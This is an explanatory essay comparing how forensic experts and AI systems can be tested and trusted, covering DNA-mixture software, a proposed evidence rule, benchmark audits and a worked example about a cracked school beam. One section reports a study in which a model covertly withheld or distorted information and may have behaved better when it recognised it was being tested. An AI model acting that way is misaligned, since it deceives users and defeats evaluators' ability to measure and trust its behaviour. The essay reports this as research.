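The 2026 experiments do not show that people trust AI systems more than human experts. Participants did not know which they were talking to, and most of the topics were political opinions, which may have no correct answer. The AI systems were also instructed to persuade, as an advocate would, rather than to give impartial advice. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a patient deciding on treatment or a juror voting on a verdict may need to be persuaded only once.

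### Comparing the cues

A dentist needed years of training to earn a board certificate, but an AI system can produce several of the usual signs of expertise in seconds. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how language models can imitate experts through citations, orderly answers and a confident tone. The table compares the main signs of expertise.

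| Cue | Can an AI system supply it? | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Confident or detailed answers | Yes, at almost no cost | Often too much trust, but too little in confident accusations of lying |
| Arguments | Yes, faster than any person | They persuade whether or not they are accurate |
| Citations | Yes, but the source may not support the answer | They can expose mistakes or create false trust |
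| Agreement | Yes, by repeating an answer | People notice consistency more than correctness |
| Credentials | It has no degree or licence of its own | These experiments did not vary them |
| Interests | It earns no fee, but its developer may profit | These experiments did not vary them |
| Past accuracy | Yes, if somebody has measured it | People respond, but perhaps too little |

Citations may be the most useful of the easily produced cues because readers can follow them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust even when they offer weak support. Citations help only readers who open and understand the sources. For other readers, they work much like the published paper that a dentist could have cited to support odds of one in six trillion.

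People can easily misread agreement between AI answers. According to research described in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people respond more to whether a model's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct. Asking the same model again is a little like asking Goldman's guru and then his followers. An ordinary user cannot know whether the model repeats right answers more often than wrong ones. Two models from different companies may be more independent, but they could still have learned the same mistake from the same text.

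An AI system has no professional licence to lose, but its maker's reputation could serve as a credential, as the FBI laboratory's name did for hair examiners. People may also generalise from what it visibly does well, as jurors may have done with dentists who testified about bite marks. Someone who has watched a chatbot fix a spreadsheet, for example, may assume that its medical advice is also reliable.

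A lawyer can question a human witness about their interests, but the interests behind an AI system's answers are harder to see. The system receives no fee and may seem neutral, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could decide which positions their models argue for. Users who compare answers from the same product would not notice a slant that all the answers share.

Past accuracy depends less on appearances, and an AI system could have an advantage here because it can be tested on thousands of questions with known answers. Users' own experience is a poorer guide to its accuracy. They soon find out if a spreadsheet formula fails, but may never learn that advice about a will or a mild symptom was wrong, so their good opinion of the system comes mainly from the subjects in which they least needed an expert.

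## Which tests of a forensic expert can be applied to an AI expert

Someone other than the user has to measure an AI expert's accuracy. PCAST's conditions for testing forensic examiners are a starting point. Courts also have some experience judging software, because crime laboratories used it to interpret DNA well before chatbots became common.

### How DNA-mixture software reaches its number

At each place in the genome that a laboratory tests, a person has two versions of a short stretch of DNA, one from each parent. An instrument draws each version as a peak, and more DNA makes a taller peak. A sample from two people can therefore have up to four peaks at one place. But the two people may share a version, and if one of them left very little DNA, a peak may not appear or may look like noise.

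Examiners traditionally treated very low peaks with caution, because chance affects them so much. Programs such as TrueAllele use them. The software tries a huge number of ways in which the contributors' DNA could have combined, and gives more weight to those that would have produced peaks like the ones in the sample. It then reports a likelihood ratio, which a New York ruling published by FindLaw explains in plain terms. For a mixture from two people, the ratio is:

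P(these peaks, if the suspect and one unknown person contributed) / P(these peaks, if two unknown people contributed)

The unknown people are assumed to be unrelated to the suspect, so a man whose brother left the DNA could get a misleadingly high ratio.

The ratio can run into the millions, but it is valid only if the program's assumptions hold. Suppose tests with known answers showed that the program gave such high ratios to one innocent person in 1,000, perhaps because laboratories sometimes misjudged the number of contributors. A reported ratio of ten million would then be worth at most 1,000 as evidence. If the suspect is one of 100 equally plausible people, a ratio of ten million gives a probability of 99.999 percent under PCAST's formula, but a ratio of 1,000 gives only 91 percent. Jurors therefore need the measured error rate as well as the program's ratio.

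### Two programs and one fingernail sample

In October 2011 someone strangled Garrett Phillips, a 12-year-old boy in Potsdam, New York. Police came to suspect Oral "Nick" Hillary. According to the court's *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (2016), the laboratory could exclude Hillary from all but one of the samples from the apartment that allowed a comparison. The exception was a mixture from under the fingernails of the boy's left hand, which held too little genetic information to include or exclude Hillary.

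In 2013 the state police laboratory asked Cybergenetics, the company that makes TrueAllele, to analyse the fingernail data. The result was inconclusive. A grand jury indicted Hillary in 2014 anyway. At the prosecution's request, the laboratory sent its data to a New Zealand institute that ran a rival program, STRmix. Slides by Cybergenetics (2019) give STRmix's match statistic as ten million.

Asking for a second opinion is reasonable, but a prosecutor can look for a favorable one among programs as easily as among forensic dentists. Nobody could check which program was right, because nobody knew whose DNA was under the boy's nails.

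In August 2016, Judge Felix Catena found the STRmix method generally accepted but barred the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not validated the program for its own work. In PCAST's terms, the result lacked validity as applied. The two companies' accounts of the ruling emphasized different parts of it. STRmix's *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* stresses that Catena found the method generally accepted, while Cybergenetics' *New York judge again precludes STRmix from Hillary trial* (2016) announced that he had rejected STRmix as reliable DNA evidence.

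Cybergenetics also wrote that its program had shown Hillary was not connected to the DNA evidence. That may be a fair summary of the hundred or more items it examined, but for the fingernail sample it is a stronger claim than "inconclusive". The judge acquitted Hillary that September. Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016) reported the verdict and criticised its competitor's software.

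A lay person would learn very little from either company's website about which program was more accurate. PCAST wanted several groups with no connection to the developers to test such programs on a wide range of mixtures, varying the number of contributors and how much DNA each had left. PCAST could then say which kinds of mixture a program worked on.

Courts have mostly continued to admit the software. In *People v Wakefield*, a New York murder case, Coccoma (2015) noted that the defence did not call the laboratory steps before the software novel, which left the program itself in dispute. He found TrueAllele's approach generally accepted, and New York's highest court upheld him in an opinion by its chief judge, DiFiore (2022), in *The People v. John Wakefield*. According to STRmix, a federal judge in New York remarked in another case that courts had "overwhelmingly admitted" testimony based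 on STRmix. Like the rulings that followed *Marx*, these admissions add nothing to what is known about errors. The validation studies are what give the software a much better scientific record than bite marks.

### The proposed Rule 707

In the DNA cases, a human expert presented the program's result, so the ordinary rules for expert testimony applied. The law is less clear if a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, gave an example in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) of a facial recognition result presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

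The committee's proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. A party offering AI output would have to meet Rule 702's conditions if that rule would apply to a human witness who gave the same conclusion. The committee had earlier rejected a draft rule on forensic methods, also numbered 707, and the new proposal's explanatory note includes some of the same criteria. A judge would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether people independent of the developer had evaluated it, and whether its training data suited the population involved.

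Some AI systems produce results that nobody can explain. The note advises judges to exclude these results in most cases, but lets a party overcome the problem by calling an expert and providing, for example, validation studies that show a low error rate. PCAST took much the same view of examiners whose judgement nobody can inspect. The note also suggests warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong. The fingerprint experiments suggest that such a general warning may make jurors doubt accurate systems as well as inaccurate ones.

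National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes the proposal's slow progress. In May 2025 the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department voting against. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, complained that the proposal could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that the need to pay for technical experts would favour the richer side.

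People also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that AI evidence was already appearing without experts, especially in criminal cases. The law professor Andrea Roth pointed out that the current rules allow this, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. But a witness in U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. Both sides may be right, since facial recognition and similar tools are not generative AI.

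On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the draft to ordinarily require an expert, but decided not to send it out for comment again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee heard from specialists in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

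Ontario may act sooner. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes a proposal that would make parties in civil cases disclose which AI system they used, how its developers trained it, and what the prompts were. Disclosure helps an opponent look for flaws, but someone still has to measure how often the system is wrong.

Lawmakers sometimes rely on a technique before anyone has validated it. European and Californian laws call for durable markings on AI-generated content, and one way to mark text is to leave a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three such methods and found that the detectors missed most of the marked texts even when nobody had reworded them. The test used only 30 texts per method and did not cover any company's production system. But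 it supports their comparison with the methods that the 2009 and 2016 reports criticised, which were also in use before anyone had validated them.

### Known answers

A test with known answers is reliable only if its answer key is correct. For years, AI companies compared their systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The AI system changes the project's code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

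That is about 82 problems, or roughly one in six of the whole set, that a system could solve correctly and still be marked as failing. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would make their scores too high. The two faults push scores in opposite directions, so no simple correction can fix an old score.

The 2001 bite-mark workshop had a similar weakness, since its answer key assumed that convicted defendants were the true biters. The programming test was easier to audit because reviewers could read each faulty test and see why it rejected good work, while nobody could observe a past bite to confirm who had made it.

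### No stake in the outcome

OpenAI competes on the benchmark it audited, so even the audit came from an interested party. AI companies also rate their own systems on matters that outsiders cannot easily check. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. The figure may be right, but neither the company nor its rating system meets PCAST's condition that the people who run a study have no stake in the result.

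Outsiders often lack the access they would need to do better. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) points out that companies protect their algorithms as trade secrets and that courts often know little about the data used to test them. In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

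Embedded evaluators could solve the access problem and still lose some of their independence. Examiners in police laboratories had all the access they wanted, and the 2009 committee worried that working for the police would influence them. The evaluators' independence depends largely on who pays them, whether the company can dismiss them, and whether they can publish bad results without its permission. The September pledges were only promises, so they are not yet a reason to trust any particular system.

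### Tests that the system cannot recognise

Like forensic examiners, AI systems may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study of training meant to reduce "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. After the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across a large set of test situations.

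The researchers could not rule out that part of this apparent thirtyfold improvement came from the models recognising the tests. The reasoning that the models wrote out before answering often mentioned that the situation was probably a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made this reasoning show more awareness of being tested, and more common when they made it show less. The rate in ordinary use, which is what a user needs to know, could therefore be higher than 0.4 percent.

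A hospital could run its own version of the airport luggage tests by mixing old cases with known outcomes into the scans an AI system reads every day. This is harder for long tasks, because a convincing imitation of a week's engineering work takes a lot of effort to build. Unlike laboratories, researchers can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but a model may respond to a test without mentioning it there.

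### Claims no stronger than the data

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reports a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. In June 2026 METR obtained three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and cautioned that the figures were not robust. Anyone who quoted only one of them as the system's ability would be claiming more than METR's data support.

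The first Ames firearms study also produced three error rates, but each has a clear meaning, so a careful reader can pick the one that fits the question. When a tester warns that none of its figures is robust, it is safer to conclude that nobody has yet measured the ability well.

Even a well-measured time horizon is easy to misread. A horizon of two hours means that the system fails about half of the two-hour tasks in the test, so a manager who needs one such task done correctly has about an even chance of getting it. If the test consisted of programming tasks, the horizon is also weak evidence of how the system would perform in medicine or bridge design.

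### Why AI systems can be easier to test than examiners

To support a claim that a false positive rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 error-free comparisons of samples from different sources. Each examiner in the first Ames study made only ten such comparisons, so one examiner would have to complete the equivalent of 300 test packets. An AI system could complete 3,000 new comparisons very quickly, so testers could measure the error rate of the same system that a court or hospital uses instead of relying on an average from other people.

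Testing for bias is also easier with an AI system. Itiel Dror had to wait years before showing examiners the same fingerprints again with a different story, and his experiment had only five examiners. A researcher can give an AI system the same prints 1,000 times, add the detective's theory in half of the runs, and start each run with no memory of the others. If the answers change when the theory is added, irrelevant information is influencing them.

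Computers can also check some answers directly. If mathematicians write a proof in a formal language, a small program can confirm that every step follows from the ones before. Brewer's imaginary jurors, asked about Fermat's Last Theorem, could rely on such a check instead of choosing between mathematicians, though someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement matched Fermat's theorem. No comparable program can confirm that a patient has a particular disease or that a builder poured the concrete properly.

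### Why they can be harder to test

AI companies replace their models within months, and a new version may make different mistakes. NIST had not finished its reviews of firearm and shoeprint analysis five years after Congress began funding such work. An AI model reviewed at that speed would be out of use before the results appeared. Testers can run the same questions on every new version, but they have to keep the questions secret and replace any that leak into the training data.

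A general-purpose system also answers far more kinds of question than a bite-mark examiner. PCAST approved some uses of DNA analysis and rejected others, although the chemistry was the same. By that standard, a chatbot that reads heart traces accurately should be trusted only on heart traces, and perhaps only on traces as clear as those in the study.

Mistakes by a widely used system are also less independent. If 500 clinics use the same model, one misleading pattern in a scan could cause the same mistake at all 500. Their agreement would then provide little more evidence than one clinic's result.

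Testing an AI expert is hardest when people want one because no human knows the answer. Testers can sometimes wait to see what happens, as they could with Goldman's eclipse. A system that predicts which patients will have a stroke, for example, can build up a track record in a few years. If nobody will ever learn the outcome, testers can only use easier cases and assume that the accuracy carries over, much as examiners assumed that experience carried over to bruised skin.

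AI systems therefore compare well with forensic examiners on narrow, repeated tasks where someone eventually learns the correct answer, such as reading a scan when a biopsy later confirms or contradicts the reading. Easy testing is much less of an advantage for open-ended advice on unusual cases, because there are few known answers to check the advice against.

### A worked case: the cracked beam

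A head teacher notices a crack in a concrete beam above the school's sports hall. The maintenance contractor uploads photographs to an AI system, which reports that the crack is superficial and the hall can stay open. The head cannot judge concrete, and 60 children are due in the hall tomorrow. She could ask the following questions in order:

1. Can someone check the answer before it matters? If an engineer can inspect the beam this afternoon, she should wait for the inspection. The AI system's answer then doesn't need to decide anything.
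2. Has anyone tested the system on cracked beams whose true condition they knew? If not, she can use its answer to prepare questions for the engineer, but it gives her no good reason to keep the hall open.
3. Did the test use this version of the system, and photographs and beams like these? Success on steel bridges suggests some skill, but it doesn't give her an error rate for this beam. For a decision about children's safety, she should treat the system as untested.
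4. Who ran the test? If only the developer did, the answer can guide choices that are cheap to reverse, such as which of several cracks the engineer should look at first. If an outside group ran it and published the results, she can go on to the error rate.
5. How often does the system call a dangerous beam safe? This matters more than its overall score, because the answer she has been given is "safe".

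Suppose an outside group tested the system on 300 beams that needed urgent repair and 700 sound ones. The system called 2 percent of the dangerous beams safe (6 of 300) and 90 percent of the sound ones safe (630 of 700). A "safe" answer is then 45 times as likely for a sound beam as for a dangerous one.

Suppose also that one in 20 cracks of this kind is dangerous. Among 2,000 beams with such cracks, the system would call 2 of the 100 dangerous ones safe, along with 1,710 of the 1,900 sound ones. About 1 in 860 of the beams it calls safe would therefore be dangerous. But with only 300 dangerous beams in the test, the true miss rate could be as high as about 4 percent, which would double the risk to roughly 1 in 430. If the engineer can't come for two days, a risk this low might justify using the hall until then, but not cancelling the visit.

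The same "safe" answer should reassure her less if the crack has been getting wider. If half of all widening cracks are dangerous, there is still about a 1 in 46 chance that this one is dangerous after a "safe" answer, and she should close the hall.

The contractor may have typed that the crack looked fine to him, so she can also check for bias herself by submitting the photographs again without his comment. If the system now rates the beam as dangerous, she should stop relying on it and close the hall. If the answer is still "safe", she has ruled out one source of bias, but she doesn't have a second opinion, because both answers came from the same system.

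A warning needs much less evidence than a reassurance here. If the system had reported that the beam was dangerous, the head could have closed the hall for two days without knowing whether the program had been tested, because a false alarm would have meant only a few missed sports lessons. Similarly, a patient can usually follow the advice "see a doctor about that mole" without knowing the system's error rate, but would need to know it before safely relying on "you don't need to see a doctor."
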